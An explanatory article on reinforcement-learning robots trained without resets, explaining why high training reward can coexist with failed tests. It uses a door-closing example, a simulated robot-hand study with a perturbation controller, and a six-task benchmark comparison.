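# Training Reward and Test Performance of Learned Robot Policies: When the Two Measures Disagree

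## What is measured while a robot learns and what is measured afterwards

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a machine improves its behaviour by trial and error, without being given examples of the correct movement. After the machine acts, it receives a numerical score called the reward, and a learning algorithm makes the actions that led to more reward more likely. Roboticists use this method for tasks such as grasping, inserting pegs and walking, where motor commands are hard to write by hand.

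A robot that learns this way produces two scores. The first is the reward it collects while it is still learning. The second comes later, when an engineer freezes what it has learned and runs it in fresh trials. The two scores often rise and fall together, but a robot can collect reward at nearly the maximum rate for most of its training and then fail every test.

### A robot and a door

*Autonomous Reinforcement Learning* (Sharma, Xu and colleagues, 2021) uses the example of a robot arm learning to close a door to explain learning without human help. The *state* at each moment includes the angles of the arm's joints, the position of the gripper and the angle of the door's hinge. The robot senses the state and sends its motors a command, called the *action*. The *policy* is the rule that turns states into actions. In modern robots it is usually a neural network, and it may assign probabilities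 to several actions instead of choosing one. The action changes the state according to the physics of the arm and door (the *dynamics*), and the robot receives a *reward*, which here is 1 for every step that leaves the door shut and 0 for every other step.

The *return* is the sum of the rewards over a trial. The algorithm usually discounts later rewards, multiplying a reward that arrives t steps from now by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward fifty steps away counts for about 0.6 of its original value. If the robot receives a reward of 1 for each step that a door stays shut, a door that stays shut forever gives a return of 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100.

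A *rollout* is one run of a policy from a starting state to the end of a trial. A *reset* restores the starting state between trials. If the task is closing a door, for example, the door has to be opened again and the arm put back. A simulator can do this with a line of code, but a laboratory needs a person or purpose-built machinery. According to Sharma and colleagues, standard practice is to reset every 100 to 1,000 steps, which is a few seconds to a few minutes of operation. Because a training run may need thousands or millions of trials, *reset-free training* is appealing. In this approach, the robot practises in one long run with no outside resets, or very rare ones, so it has to open the door itself before it can practise closing it again.

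Most of the algorithms in use also learn a *value function*, V(s), an estimate of the return that will follow from state s under the current policy. After each step from a state s to a next state s′, with reward r, the simplest algorithm of this type makes the update

V(s) ← V(s) + α [ r + γ V(s′) − V(s) ]

where α is a small step size. The estimate for s moves a little towards the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the state that came next. Researchers call this *bootstrapping*, because one estimate leans on another. It lets the robot learn at every step without waiting for the trial to end. It also means that value spreads backwards from the reward one state at a time, along routes the robot has actually travelled.

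### Where trials start and where the time goes

The usual yardstick for a policy π is its expected discounted return:

J(π) = E[ r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + … ], with the first state s₀ drawn from ρ

E is the average over chance events, and ρ is the *start-state distribution*, the probability of a trial beginning in each possible state. The same policy can have a different J for each choice of ρ. For example, a policy that can hold a door shut but cannot close it has a J of 100 if every trial begins with the door shut and 0 if every trial begins with it open.

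*State visitation* is the share of time that a robot spends in each state. The discounted version, in the form that *On the Global Optimum Convergence of Momentum-based Policy Gradient* (2021) gives, weights early steps more heavily:

d(s) = (1 − γ) [ P(s₀ = s) + γ P(s₁ = s) + γ² P(s₂ = s) + … ]

P(s₁ = s) is the probability that the robot is in state s after one step, and so on. The factor (1 − γ) makes the shares add up to one. J(π) is the average reward, weighted by these shares, divided by (1 − γ). A policy that keeps the door shut for 80% of its discounted time has a J of 80.

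A learner's visitation also determines what it has data about. *Coverage* is the extent to which training visited the states that matter at test time often enough to learn from them. Theorists express it as a ratio, the concentrability coefficient, which *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes as a measure of how far the best policy's visitation departs from the data. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives an example with machines that are either in good order or worn. The maintenance crew that produced the data rarely let a machine wear out, so worn machines take up under 5% of the discounted time in the records. The policy under study would spend nearly a third of its time with worn machines, about 6.6 times as much. An estimate is possible in principle because the records include some worn machines, but it rests on few data about a condition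 the policy would often encounter. Because nobody knows the best policy in advance, practitioners can't compute the coefficient exactly from data and use approximations instead.

### Five ingredients of a score

Five things go into any score for a robot's behaviour, and each can differ between training and test.

The most obvious difference between training and testing is the starting state. A test of door closing begins with the door open, but in reset-free training each stretch of practice begins wherever the last one ended, so the door may already be shut.

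The robot can also choose actions differently during training and testing. During training, it usually adds some randomness to its actions so that it tries alternatives, and testers usually switch this exploration noise off. Sharma and colleagues build this separation into their definition of a learning algorithm. At every step, the algorithm outputs an action to take and its current best guess at a good policy, and the action need not come from that policy.

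The dynamics also change when a robot trains on a simulated hinge and is then tested on a real one, which has friction and play. The reward function can change too. During training, a neural network might use camera images to detect whether the door is shut, while at test time a person checks the latch.

The two measures also differ in which policies they score. A training curve plots reward against training time. Because learning keeps changing the policy, the curve covers many policies, each used only briefly, while a test scores a single frozen one. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate averaging over a training curve with a program that learns a simple maze. They plot the return of each trial across all the steps of that trial, then average over the whole curve. In one run the average was 0.827, while the returns near the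 end hovered between 0.84 and 0.86. The two are close because the program learned the maze early and spent most of the run repeating a good route. Patterson and colleagues compare averaging to fitting a horizontal line to the curve, which hides any steady climb or sudden drop.

### Splitting up the gap

When several ingredients change at once, how much of the gap belongs to each? Bank forecasters have the same problem when this year's loss forecast differs from last year's and the loans, the economic scenario and the model have all changed. Mei and Lin (2026), in *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes*, describe the usual remedy, which is to replace one input at a time and rerun the forecast after each replacement. It carries over to robots without trouble. Let F₀ be the average reward per step under training conditions and F₅ the average under test conditions. Between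 them lie four hybrids, F₁ to F₄, each with one more ingredient switched from its training version to its test version. Then

F₀ − F₅ = (F₀ − F₁) + (F₁ − F₂) + (F₂ − F₃) + (F₃ − F₄) + (F₄ − F₅)

This is a telescoping sum, in which each intermediate score is added once and subtracted once, so the terms always add up to the whole gap. But the size of each term depends on the order of the changes, because the ingredients interact.

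The two measures can disagree, as in this example with invented numbers. A robot learning to close a door trains for 200,000 steps without resets, starting with the door open. It earns no reward for the first 60,000 steps, then accidentally knocks the door shut and keeps it shut for the remaining 140,000, earning 1 per step. Its average training reward is 140,000 / 200,000 = 0.70. An engineer then freezes the final policy, switches off the exploration noise and runs ten trials of 200 steps, each starting with the door open. The robot never closes the door in these trials, so its test score is 0.

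Researchers often average over only the last part of the training curve to leave out the clumsy early policies. Here that would make the problem worse, because this robot earned a perfect 1.00 over the last tenth of training.

The one-step update explains why so little was learned. Suppose the algorithm keeps a separate value estimate for each state, all starting at zero, with α = 0.1 and γ = 0.99. When the door falls shut, the update raises the estimate for the state just before (door ajar, gripper against it) from 0 to 0.1, because the reward was 1 and the estimate for the shut door was still 0. Over the next thousands of steps, the estimate for the shut door climbs towards 100, but the estimate for the door ajar stays at 0.1 because the robot never passes through that state again. The problem is much milder in real systems, because they store past steps and learn from them repeatedly,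 and a neural network applies some of what it learns in one state to similar states. But the robot still has only one example of a door closing to learn from.

Coverage measures the shortage. If the accidental closing took 20 steps, the robot spent 0.01% of its training in the states between open and shut. A competent policy that needed 20 steps to close the door would spend 10% of a 200-step trial in those states, a share 1,000 times as large. The 60,000 steps with the door open do not help much, since only the last few led to the door closing.

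We can split up the gap of 0.70 by dividing the training run into 1,000 stretches of 200 steps, the length of a test trial. The first 300 begin with the door open and score 0, and the other 700 score 1. Training and test have the same dynamics and reward, so those terms are zero, leaving the policy, the starting state and the noise. We also assume, as another invented number, that the final policy with the noise left on earns 0.10 per step from an open door, because random jolts occasionally push the door shut. The table shows the changes made in two different orders, with the fall in score from each change in brackets.

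| | Starting state before noise | Noise before starting state |
|---|---|---|
| Training conditions | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| First change | final policy throughout: 0.73 (−0.03) | final policy throughout: 0.73 (−0.03) |
| Second change | door open at every start: 0.10 (0.63) | noise off: 0.70 (0.03) |
| Third change | noise off: 0.00 (0.10) | door open at every start: 0.00 (0.70) |

Both columns add up to 0.70, but the noise accounts for 0.10 of the gap in the left-hand column and 0.03 in the other. This is because jolts matter only when the door is open, and the left-hand column has far more open doors by the time the noise is turned off. We can safely conclude that the starting state contributes the most, since it does so in both columns, but the exact contribution of the noise is uncertain.

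Averaging each ingredient's term over every possible order removes the dependence on order. This average is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing out a joint gain. *Why did the Model Fail?* (2022) applies it to machine-learning models whose accuracy changes when their data change, and proves that a part of the data that has not changed receives a share of exactly zero. With five ingredients, the calculation needs a score for all 32 combinations of training and test versions, 30 of them hybrids. Mei and Lin add a condition that is harder to meet in robotics than in banking: every hybrid must make sense and be possible to run. Recreating a thousand starting positions from a training run on a physical arm would take a lot of work. Running the final policy from an open door, once with noise and once without, would take much less and would tell an engineer most of what they want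 to know about this robot.

The pattern also appears in published simulation experiments. *The Ingredients of Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Yu and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated robot hand trained without resets that kept its object near the goal during training but did very badly when tested. On the simulated door task of Sharma and colleagues, a standard learner with very rare resets collected reward during training but scored zero at the end.

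### Why people read training curves anyway

Sometimes the training reward is what the engineer cares about. *RL Researchers Need to Distinguish Between Solving Simulators and Using Simulators* (Vandergrift, Elelimy and White, 2026) describes a program that learns to dose chemicals at a water treatment plant while it runs the plant. Its mistakes cost money as it makes them, and the noise-free policy that a test would score never controls the plant. Similarly, if the door robot's job were to keep one particular door shut from the day it was installed, 0.70 would be a fair score. That score is misleading only if the robot's job is to close doors that it finds open. Sharma and colleagues therefore define separate measures for a robot that learns on the job and for one that finishes learning before it starts work.

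More often the reason is that testing takes extra robot time. The algorithm needs the rewards to learn, so they are already saved, and plotting them takes no more time on the robot. Vandergrift and colleagues point out that for a test the robot has to stop learning and run a fixed policy, and that outside a simulator those runs use up time with the real system.

What gets measured also depends partly on custom. *Reinforcement Learning Tips and Tricks*, from the widely used software library Stable-Baselines3, calls the training curve "a good proxy" that underestimates true performance, since exploration noise usually lowers training scores. It still recommends testing the policy at regular intervals in a separate environment and averaging over 5 to 20 trials each time. This advice is sensible for a simulated robot with ordinary resets, but the door robot's training curve overestimates its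 true performance.

The time and labour needed for tests on real robots grow quickly. Zhou, Atreya and colleagues (2025) report in *AutoEval* that a full comparison of one robot model, OpenVLA, with its rivals took more than 2,500 rollouts on four robot set-ups, and over 100 hours of human labour to reset scenes, run policies and record successes. With better organisation, the benchmark *RoboDojo* (2026) completed 180 real trials in 202 minutes, including resets, or a little over a minute each. Even at that pace, running ten trials after every 10,000 steps of the door robot's training would mean 200 trials and take about 3.7 hours. Ten trials also give only a rough estimate of the success rate. If all ten fail, the result is still compatible, at the usual 95% confidence, with a true success rate as high as 26%.

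Human labour still limits how much testing can be done on real robots. *From Rollout to Reset* (2026) notes that in the established real-robot benchmarks a person still arranges the scene before every rollout, and that even rigorous protocols rely on human raters to judge the outcome. This is a particular problem for reset-free training, because each test brings back the labour that the method was meant to save. Zhou and colleagues automate most of this work with one network that judges success and a second policy that restores the scene. Their system runs about 500 trials a day and calls for human help roughly three times. Each new task takes one to three hours of human effort to set up, including about a hundred demonstrations of how to restore the scene, which for the door robot would mean demonstrations of opening the door.

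## A robot hand trained without resets that scored well in training and failed when tested

Zhu and colleagues, from Berkeley, Oxford and the University of Washington, wanted a robot that could practise overnight with nobody in the room. Most laboratory robots at the time depended on extra equipment. One earlier experiment used a motion-capture system to track the object, another used a sensor on a door to supply the reward, and a third used an extra robot to pick up the balls that the first one dropped. Zhu and colleagues removed such equipment, so their robot had to learn from its own camera, work out its own reward and do without resets. They posted the results in April 2020 and presented them that year at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. They found the disagreement between training and test scores while investigating which of the three conditions made learning so hard.

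### The hand and its task

The hand, called D'Claw, has three fingers with three joints each. Robohub's *Dexterous manipulation with reinforcement learning* describes earlier work with a three-fingered hand of this kind and puts its cost at under $2,500, compared with about $15,000 for the higher-end Allegro hand.

For the analysis the group used a simulated copy. Under the fingers lies a loose three-pronged object, 15 cm across, in a box 30 cm square. The hand has to push and turn the object from any starting pose (its position and orientation together) to the centre of the box, at one particular angle. The error measure is the pose distance:

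pose distance = (distance from goal position) / 0.25 m + (angle from goal orientation) / π

The group counted training as successful once the average pose distance fell below 0.15. An object can meet this threshold while 3.75 cm out of place if its angle is correct, or while rotated 27 degrees from the target if its position is correct.

The hand-written reward, which the study calls the true reward, uses the same two errors on a logarithmic scale:

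r = −2 log(distance from goal position) − log(angle from goal orientation)

Halving the position error adds about 1.4 to the reward at every step, whether the error shrinks from 8 cm to 4 cm or from 2 mm to 1 mm. A hand that already has the object near the goal can therefore still increase its reward by holding the object even closer to the goal.

### Cameras, learned rewards and missing resets

Zhu and colleagues used soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm that trains a policy and a value function together and reuses stored steps many times. They ran it under every combination of three choices. The robot received either the object's exact position and angle or only camera images, trained with or without resets, and got its reward from either the formula above or a learned model called VICE (variational inverse control with events).

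VICE replaces the reward formula with a neural network, which learns to tell a person's photographs of the finished task from images that the robot collects as it practises. Zhu and colleagues used 200 goal images for each task, which took less than an hour to collect on the real hand. If the network gives an image probability p of showing success, the reward is log(p / (1 − p)), which is 0 when p is 0.5, about 2.2 when p is 0.9 and about 4.6 when p is 0.99.

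The network trains on equal numbers of goal images and images from the robot's own store, and all of the robot's images are labelled as failures, including any that show the object at the goal. In principle, the reward should shrink over time if the robot stays at the goal, because its store fills with images that look just like the goal images but are labelled as failures, which pulls p back towards one half.

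The table gives the approximate number of steps before the average training pose distance, over three runs, fell below 0.15.

| What the robot senses and what rewards it | With resets | Without resets |
|---|---|---|
| Exact state, true reward | 200,000 | 500,000 |
| Exact state, goal-image reward | 700,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Camera images, true reward | 800,000 | never |
| Camera images, goal-image reward | never | never |

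With exact state, training without resets takes 300,000 more steps under either reward. The real hand takes ten actions a second, so this would add a little over eight hours of practice, which is modest if it removes the need for a human helper. Camera images look like the bigger obstacle, since no learner that relied on them reached the threshold without resets. An engineer who saw only this table would probably conclude that learning from exact state works without resets but takes longer.

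### What the tests showed

The group then tested the policies that had learned from exact state without resets. During training the object had been close to the goal. The tests started the object in other poses, and the errors were very large.

The published comparison is a graph covering 700,000 steps, with one curve for training and one for testing. *How to Train Your Robot* (Gupta, 2021), a doctoral thesis by one of the study's authors, reprints it with readable axes. The formula in the appendix divides the term in metres by 0.25 before adding the angle term, but the label on the vertical axis omits this division. Heights on the graph may therefore not be comparable with the threshold of 0.15, but the gap between the curves is clear.

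The same threshold measures different abilities in the two columns of the table. With resets, every trial moves the object away from where the robot left it, so the average stays low only if the robot keeps bringing the object back. Without resets, the object needs to reach the goal only once, which can happen by accident, as it did when the door fell shut. The robot that met the threshold after 500,000 steps without resets may therefore have learned only to leave the object alone, so that figure may not be comparable with the 200,000 steps needed with resets.

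### Staying at the goal

In a blog post about the study, Zhu and colleagues explain that once the robot has completed the task, its best option is to stay at the goal. Moving the object away would reduce its reward, and without resets nothing else will move the object. Holding still is therefore nearly the best possible policy under the training conditions, and not a fault in the learning algorithm.

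As with the door robot, staying put produces little data about anything else. Soft actor-critic trained here on random batches of 256 stored steps. If the object was away from the goal in 5% of the stored steps (an invented figure), each batch would contain about 13 such steps, spread over every position and angle the object had passed through. The network would train mostly on holding still and very little on pushing an object out of a corner.

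A reset also provides information about the task, because the choice of where trials begin determines which states the policy must succeed from. Resets make the start-state distribution ρ in the expected return J(π) part of training. Without them, training gives a robot that has reached the goal no incentive to prepare for an object that lies anywhere else. *Intelligent Switching for Reset-Free RL* (2024) adds that resets let a robot practise from the same states repeatedly without first learning how to get there, and free it from parts of the state space where it has run into trouble.

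A robot trained without resets can also get stuck away from the goal, for example with the object jammed against a wall, which Zhu and colleagues list as a separate problem. But the pose distance would then be large in training as well as in testing. Of the two ways to get stuck, only being stuck at the goal produces a good training score and a bad test score, which supports the group's explanation. They say only that the poor test results were "likely" due to the lack of varied data.

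### A second policy that disturbs the object

Earlier researchers had dealt with missing resets by training a second policy, a reset controller, to return the robot and object to one chosen starting state. This makes reset-free learning resemble ordinary trials, and keeping the starting states similar was meant to make learning easier. Zhu and colleagues thought instead that the starting states should vary more, because the robot's range of experience was already too narrow. A simulator can supply that variety directly, as in the diverse resets of *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026), but a physical robot with no helper has to create it.

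Their solution was a *perturbation controller*, a second policy that moves the object into unfamiliar states. Training then runs in a loop:

1. The task policy acts for a fixed number of steps and tries to bring the object to the goal.
2. The perturbation controller takes over with the object wherever it now lies. It acts for the same number of steps, and its only reward is for reaching states that the robot has rarely visited.
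3. Steps from both policies go into one shared store, and each policy learns from batches drawn from it.
4. The task policy takes over again, starting from wherever the perturbation controller left the object.

The loop needs a way to measure unfamiliarity. Counting visits would not work, because the robot almost never sees exactly the same camera image twice. The group used *random network distillation*, a method from *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018) that involves two neural networks. One of them, f, has random weights that never change, so it turns each state s into an arbitrary but fixed list of numbers. The other, f̂, trains on the states the robot visits and learns to predict those numbers. The novelty reward is the prediction error:

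novelty(s) = ‖ f̂(s) − f(s) ‖²

The error shrinks for states similar to those the robot has visited often, because f̂ has been trained on those, and stays large for unfamiliar states. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* checks this with images of handwritten digits. The predictor was trained on a mixture of zeros and one other digit, and the more examples of the other digit the mixture contained, the smaller the error on new images of it. The paper also considers the objection that a powerful enough training method might find a predictor that copies f perfectly everywhere, so that no state would look new.

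In the box, this reward discourages leaving the object in one place. After the object has been at the goal for a long time, that position has almost no novelty, so the perturbation controller gets more reward for pushing the object somewhere else, perhaps into a corner. The task policy then has to start from the corner. As the corner becomes familiar, its novelty reward drops too, and the controller moves the object to other positions and angles.

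According to the paper's main text, the task policy receives only the goal-image reward, but the algorithm in the appendix adds a weighted novelty bonus. Gupta's reprint of the algorithm omits the lines that set the rewards, so it does not resolve the discrepancy. If the task policy did receive the bonus, it too could earn reward by leaving the goal, and the perturbation controller was not the only new source of variety.

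The perturbation controller doesn't make learning from images easier, so Zhu and colleagues added a *variational autoencoder*, a network that learns to compress each image into a short list of numbers from which it can roughly rebuild the image. The policy works from this list, which is closer to the exact state that had made learning easier. They call the whole system R3L, for real-world robotic reinforcement learning.

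### Taking the system apart

To find out which parts of R3L mattered, Zhu and colleagues compared it with versions that lacked one or both parts (an ablation study) and with the older kind of reset controller. They used three simulated tasks: repositioning the loose object, turning a three-pronged valve to a set angle, and sliding four beads along an abacus rod until two lay at each end. They trained every version without resets, using camera images and the goal-image reward, and ran each with ten random seeds. Tests began from 15 poses in the repositioning task and from 8 in each of the others. In every task one of the starting poses was the goal itself, so a policy that does nothing would pass one test.

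| Version | What moves the object away from the goal | Compressed images | Outcome on object repositioning |
|---|---|---|---|
| R3L | perturbation controller | yes | best performance |
| R3L without the autoencoder | perturbation controller | no | does not solve the task |
| Autoencoder only | nothing | yes | cannot reach the goal from new starting poses |
| Neither addition | nothing | no | does not solve the task |
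| Reset controller with autoencoder | a policy with a fixed second target | yes | varies widely with the target |

The simpler versions did better on the valve and the beads, where some reached good test scores. This fits the coverage explanation, although the study does not test it directly. A valve has only one angle to vary, so a hand that handles it for a few hours will probably turn it through most of the circle. The loose object has two coordinates and an angle, so many more of its possible poses can go unvisited.

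The reset controller alternated between two targets, the goal and one other pose, and its test performance varied a great deal across the three other poses that Zhu and colleagues tried. The first was about 7 cm from the goal and rotated by 180 degrees, a pose distance of 1.28. The second was in the same place as the goal but rotated by 60 degrees (0.33). The third had the same angle as the goal but was just under 6 cm away (0.23). Zhu and colleagues warn that two targets very close together may produce so little exploration that the robot does no better than one with a single goal.

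If narrow experience is the cause, the most distant target should have produced the best policy. Readers cannot check this because the published result pools all three targets. The result does show a practical weakness of reset controllers, since someone has to pick a second target for each new task without knowing in advance which one will work.

### How well the ablations support the explanation

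The most informative comparison is between R3L and the version with only the autoencoder. Both used the same image compression and the same type of reward, but only R3L, which also had a perturbation controller, learned to reposition the object from new starting poses. For the simulated tasks, the group trained the autoencoder on images of randomly sampled states, which showed the object in many places, so unfamiliar images do not explain the failure. The robot without a perturbation controller could represent those scenes but still could not act well in them, which suggests that it lacked experience of moving the object from those places.

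But Zhu and colleagues saw good training scores and bad test scores when the learner had exact state, while the ablations used camera images. According to the earlier table, a plain learner with images and no resets never reached the training threshold. For the ablations, the group reports only test performance. The ablations therefore show that the perturbation controller fixes poor test performance, but not that it does so for a robot that was also scoring well in training.

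The controller also changes several things at once. It gives the task policy new starting poses, interrupts long stays at the goal, and adds its own steps to the shared store. The task policy may also have had a novelty bonus. All of these widen the robot's experience, so there is fairly good evidence that too little coverage limited the robot's skill, but weaker evidence for any particular explanation of how it did so.

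The study also does not report how much time the robot spent at the goal, though the training score gives some idea. If 0.15 is an average over time, the object was at a pose distance of 0.5 or more for at most 30% of that time, because 30% at 0.5 would produce an average of 0.15 even if the distance was zero for the rest. So the object must have been fairly near the goal for most of the period in which the robot met the threshold. The graph of the reversal also lacks a control, because both of its curves come from reset-free learning. A test curve for policies trained with resets would have shown how much of the gap was due to the missing resets.

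A cleaner experiment would keep exact state, the true reward and the same learning algorithm, and vary only where the object lies at the start of each stretch of practice. It would record how often the robot visited each region of the box, then check whether test success from a region rises with the number of visits. This would take little effort in simulation. Until someone does it for this task, the claim is probably best described as "likely".

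### Tests on the real hand

Zhu and colleagues also trained the physical D'Claw, with one colour camera as its only sensor. They gave it the valve and bead tasks but not the loose object, so they did not test on hardware the task that had shown the reversal in simulation. They compared the perturbation controller, this time without the autoencoder, with a plain learner that used the same goal-image reward, and both trained unattended.

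The laboratory had no instruments to track the valve or the beads, so nobody could measure true performance during training. The group saved copies of the policy at regular intervals and tested them afterwards. Each valve test began from one of 8 angles, spaced 45 degrees apart, and counted as a success if the valve finished within 15 degrees of the goal. For the bead tests, a person arranged the beads by hand into each of 8 starting patterns, and all four beads had to finish within 2 cm of their goal positions on a 22 cm rod.

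The policies trained with the perturbation controller succeeded from nearly all the starting positions, while the plain learner failed from most of them. On the valve task, the plain learner did especially badly from angles far from the goal. On the bead task, it succeeded consistently only when the beads started in the goal pattern. This is what one would expect if the robot had learned little more than to leave a finished task alone. The success rates are rough because each saved policy had 8 trials, but chance is unlikely to explain why the successes were concentrated on the one start that needed no work.

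The reported training times conflict, and the sources firmly support only a range from 5 to about 20 hours. A caption in the main text gives 17 hours for the valve and 5 for the beads. The appendix gives 5 hours for the valve, and 17 in a caption that also names the valve but, judging by its place in the sequence, belongs to the beads. The appendix also reports that the group evaluated the bead policy at around 20 hours, when it succeeded in more than 80% of ten trials, compared with 10% for a random policy. The main caption therefore probably has the two numbers swapped, but Gupta's thesis repeats the same conflicting figures.

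### Where the repair stops working

The real-world tasks were simple, and Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the system is mostly limited to small workspaces. Gupta writes that a simple perturbation controller is hard to extend to more complex problems. In a follow-up from the same group, *Reset-Free Reinforcement Learning via Multi-Task Learning* (2021), the robot learns several tasks that undo one another. When a hand drops an object, it can practise moving the object back to the centre and picking it up again. The system still uses random disturbance as a fallback. If the object is still off-centre just after the robot has tried to centre it, a perturbation policy pushes the object before the next attempt.

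R3L can also fail for reasons unrelated to coverage. *Reset-free Reinforcement Learning with World Models* (2024) tried it in a simulated U-shaped maze, where the robot received coordinates instead of images. The goal classifier gave high rewards to places whose coordinates were close to the goal's, even when a wall between them made the route long. The robot went to a corner near its starting point and stayed there. A perturbation controller can move the robot to new places, but the task policy will still head for the wrong place afterwards.

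*CRONOS* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, November 2026) studied reset-free training of much larger policies called vision-language-action models. These are neural networks that are trained in advance on large collections of robot demonstrations and can follow written instructions. In simulation, the robot carried out one pick-and-place task after another on the same table, with 80 steps for each. The model SpatialVLA reached a success rate of 65% when the scene was reset before every task, but only 2% when it was reset once every 32 tasks (2,560 steps).

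Here objects drifted apart until some lay beyond the arm's reach. The robot did not get stuck at a goal, because each new instruction required it to move something again. Success during training peaked just after each reset and then decayed, so an engineer would have seen the problem in the training curve. The robot hand's misleadingly high training score seems to depend on having a single goal that nothing undoes.

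Wu and colleagues also tried a perturbation policy, based on the one in R3L, that practised moving the last object to another valid place on the table or to another receptacle. With it, SpatialVLA failed to learn any of the tasks. They give two reasons: moving objects around was as hard to learn as the original tasks, and the robot could still put things out of reach while practising. They got better results with a script that checked the scene between tasks and forced a reset whenever an object had fallen off the table or out of reach. The script raised success from 14% to 64% in runs that already returned the arm to a standard position before each task, and it was still the best method when every method was allowed the same 1,000 resets. D'Claw didn't need such a script because its valve was fixed in place, its beads were on a rod and its loose object was in a box.

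## Six simulated robot tasks scored both over the whole training run and from fresh starts

Zhu and colleagues saw training and test scores disagree on one simulated task. In December 2021 Sharma and colleagues published EARL (Environments for Autonomous Reinforcement Learning), a broader comparison on six simulated tasks with very rare resets. They scored each learning method twice, by the reward it collected over its whole training run and by tests of its policy from fresh starts. They also tested a reference robot that had trained with ordinary resets.

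### Deployed and continuing evaluation

*Deployed evaluation* suits a robot that finishes learning before it starts work. At every training step t, the algorithm A has a current best guess at a good policy, π_t, and J(π_t) is the expected return of that policy when trials begin from the start-state distribution ρ. Deployed evaluation adds up how far these guesses fall short of the best possible policy, π*:

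D(A) = [J(π*) − J(π₀)] + [J(π*) − J(π₁)] + [J(π*) − J(π₂)] + …

A lower total is better. Every step at which the policy is still poor adds to it, so if two methods end up equally good, the one that learns faster has the lower total. J(π*) is the same for all methods, so it doesn't affect comparisons. In practice, Sharma and colleagues plot J(π_t) against training time and also report its value for the final policy.

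*Continuing evaluation* suits a robot that learns on the job. It ignores π_t and averages the rewards for the actions that the robot actually takes:

C(A) = the limit of E[ r₀ + r₁ + … + r_h ] / h as h grows without bound

Here a higher score is better. Taken literally, the limit ignores any period of practice that eventually ends. A robot that practises closing a door for a million steps and then leaves it shut forever scores 1. A robot that knocks the door shut by accident and never touches it again also scores 1, although only the first can close doors. Real training runs are finite, so Sharma and colleagues average over the steps in the run, which means every step of practice with the door open lowers the score.

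### The tasks and the test schedule

| Task | What the robot has to do | Steps between resets in training | Steps in a test trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabletop organisation | carry a mug to one of four marked places with a simple gripper | 200,000 | 200 |
| Door closing | close an open door with a robot arm | 200,000 | 300 |
| Peg insertion | pick up a peg from the table and insert it | 100,000 | 200 |
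| Kitchen | work a microwave, a burner and cabinets in combination | 100,000 | 400 |
| Light bulb | pick up a bulb with a four-fingered hand and move it to a set place | 400,000 | 400 |
| Walking in a pen | walk to given points in an enclosure on four legs | 100,000 | 1,000 |

The stretches between resets are 100 to 1,000 times as long as a test trial. In the first three tasks, the reward is 1 while the object is at its goal and 0 otherwise. A robot acting at random would rarely find this reward, so each method's store of past steps initially contains a few demonstrations of doing and undoing the task. The door task has five of each. The other three tasks have no demonstrations, but their rewards rise gradually as the robot gets closer to the goal.

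After every 10,000 training steps, Sharma and colleagues ran the current policy ten times from fresh starts and averaged the returns. They kept these trials out of the learner's data. They trained each method with five random seeds, so each final test score is based on about 50 trials.

### Learning to undo the task

The plain method in EARL is soft actor-critic, the algorithm from the robot-hand study. It optimizes the task reward throughout training. Sharma and colleagues point out that its random actions would eventually reopen a shut door, but that this is a very inefficient way to get more practice.

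*Forward-backward learning* alternates between two policies. The forward policy attempts the task for a fixed number of steps. The backward policy, a reset controller like the one in the robot-hand study, then runs for the same number of steps and is rewarded for returning the robot and the objects to where trials normally begin. *Leave no Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues, 2017) also used the backward policy as a safeguard. The backward policy's value function estimates whether it could still undo the forward policy's actions, and the robot abandons the attempt if the forward policy seems about to do something irreversible.

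Forward-backward learning makes every attempt start from the full distance, which is hard for a robot that has barely begun to learn. VaPRL (value-accelerated persistent reinforcement learning), which Sharma, Gupta and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning via Subgoal Curricula*, starts closer to the goal and moves outwards. It uses a single policy that receives a goal as one of its inputs. Before each attempt at a task goal g, the robot first goes to a starting goal:

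start(g) = the state s closest to the normal starting states, among those where V(s, g) ≥ ε

V(s, g) estimates how well the current policy can reach g from s, and ε is a fixed threshold. If the reward is 1 for reaching the goal and there is no discounting, V is the probability of success. Suppose trials normally begin with the door open at 90 degrees, and the robot's estimated chance of closing it is 0.9 from 10 degrees, 0.6 from 30 and 0.2 from 60 (these numbers are invented). With ε = 0.5, the robot opens the door to 30 degrees and practises from there. Once its estimated chance from 60 degrees reaches 0.5, it starts from 60, and later from 90.

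VaPRL needs demonstrations to supply candidate starting states, so Sharma and colleagues ran it only on the first three tasks. They also tested R3L, which uses a novelty-seeking perturbation controller.

### The two sets of scores

The first table covers the tasks with demonstrations. Training scores are average rewards per step over the whole run. Test scores are average returns of the final policy, on a scale where 1 is the best possible. The numbers in brackets are standard errors, which indicate how much an average over five runs would vary by chance.

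| Method | Tabletop, training | Tabletop, test | Door, training | Door, test | Peg, training | Peg, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.012 (0.004) | 0.32 (0.17) | 0.373 (0.073) | 0.00 (0.00) | under 0.001 | 0.00 (0.00) |
| Forward-backward | 0.005 (0.001) | 0.94 (0.04) | 0.329 (0.080) | 1.00 (0.00) | 0.003 (0.003) | 0.00 (0.00) |
| R3L | 0.001 (0.000) | 0.96 (0.04) | 0.369 (0.016) | 0.54 (0.18) | under 0.001 | 0.00 (0.00) |
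| VaPRL | 0.009 (0.000) | 0.98 (0.02) | 0.574 (0.085) | 0.94 (0.05) | under 0.001 | 0.02 (0.02) |
| Plain, with ordinary resets | not reported | 0.80 (0.11) | not reported | 1.00 (0.00) | not reported | 1.00 (0.00) |

On door closing, the plain method kept the door shut for about 37% of its training and then failed every test. Forward-backward learning had a slightly lower training reward but passed every test. The reference robot, a control that the robot-hand study lacked, used the plain method with ordinary resets and also passed every test. This is good evidence that the missing resets caused the plain method's failure.

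The plain method's training reward is 0.044 higher than forward-backward learning's, but the standard error of that difference is about 0.11, so the experiment doesn't show that the plain method collects more reward on this task. VaPRL had the highest training reward, but its lead over the plain method is only about 1.8 standard errors, which is weak evidence with five runs each. Training reward therefore didn't clearly separate the three methods, even though their test scores were 0.00, 0.54 and 1.00.

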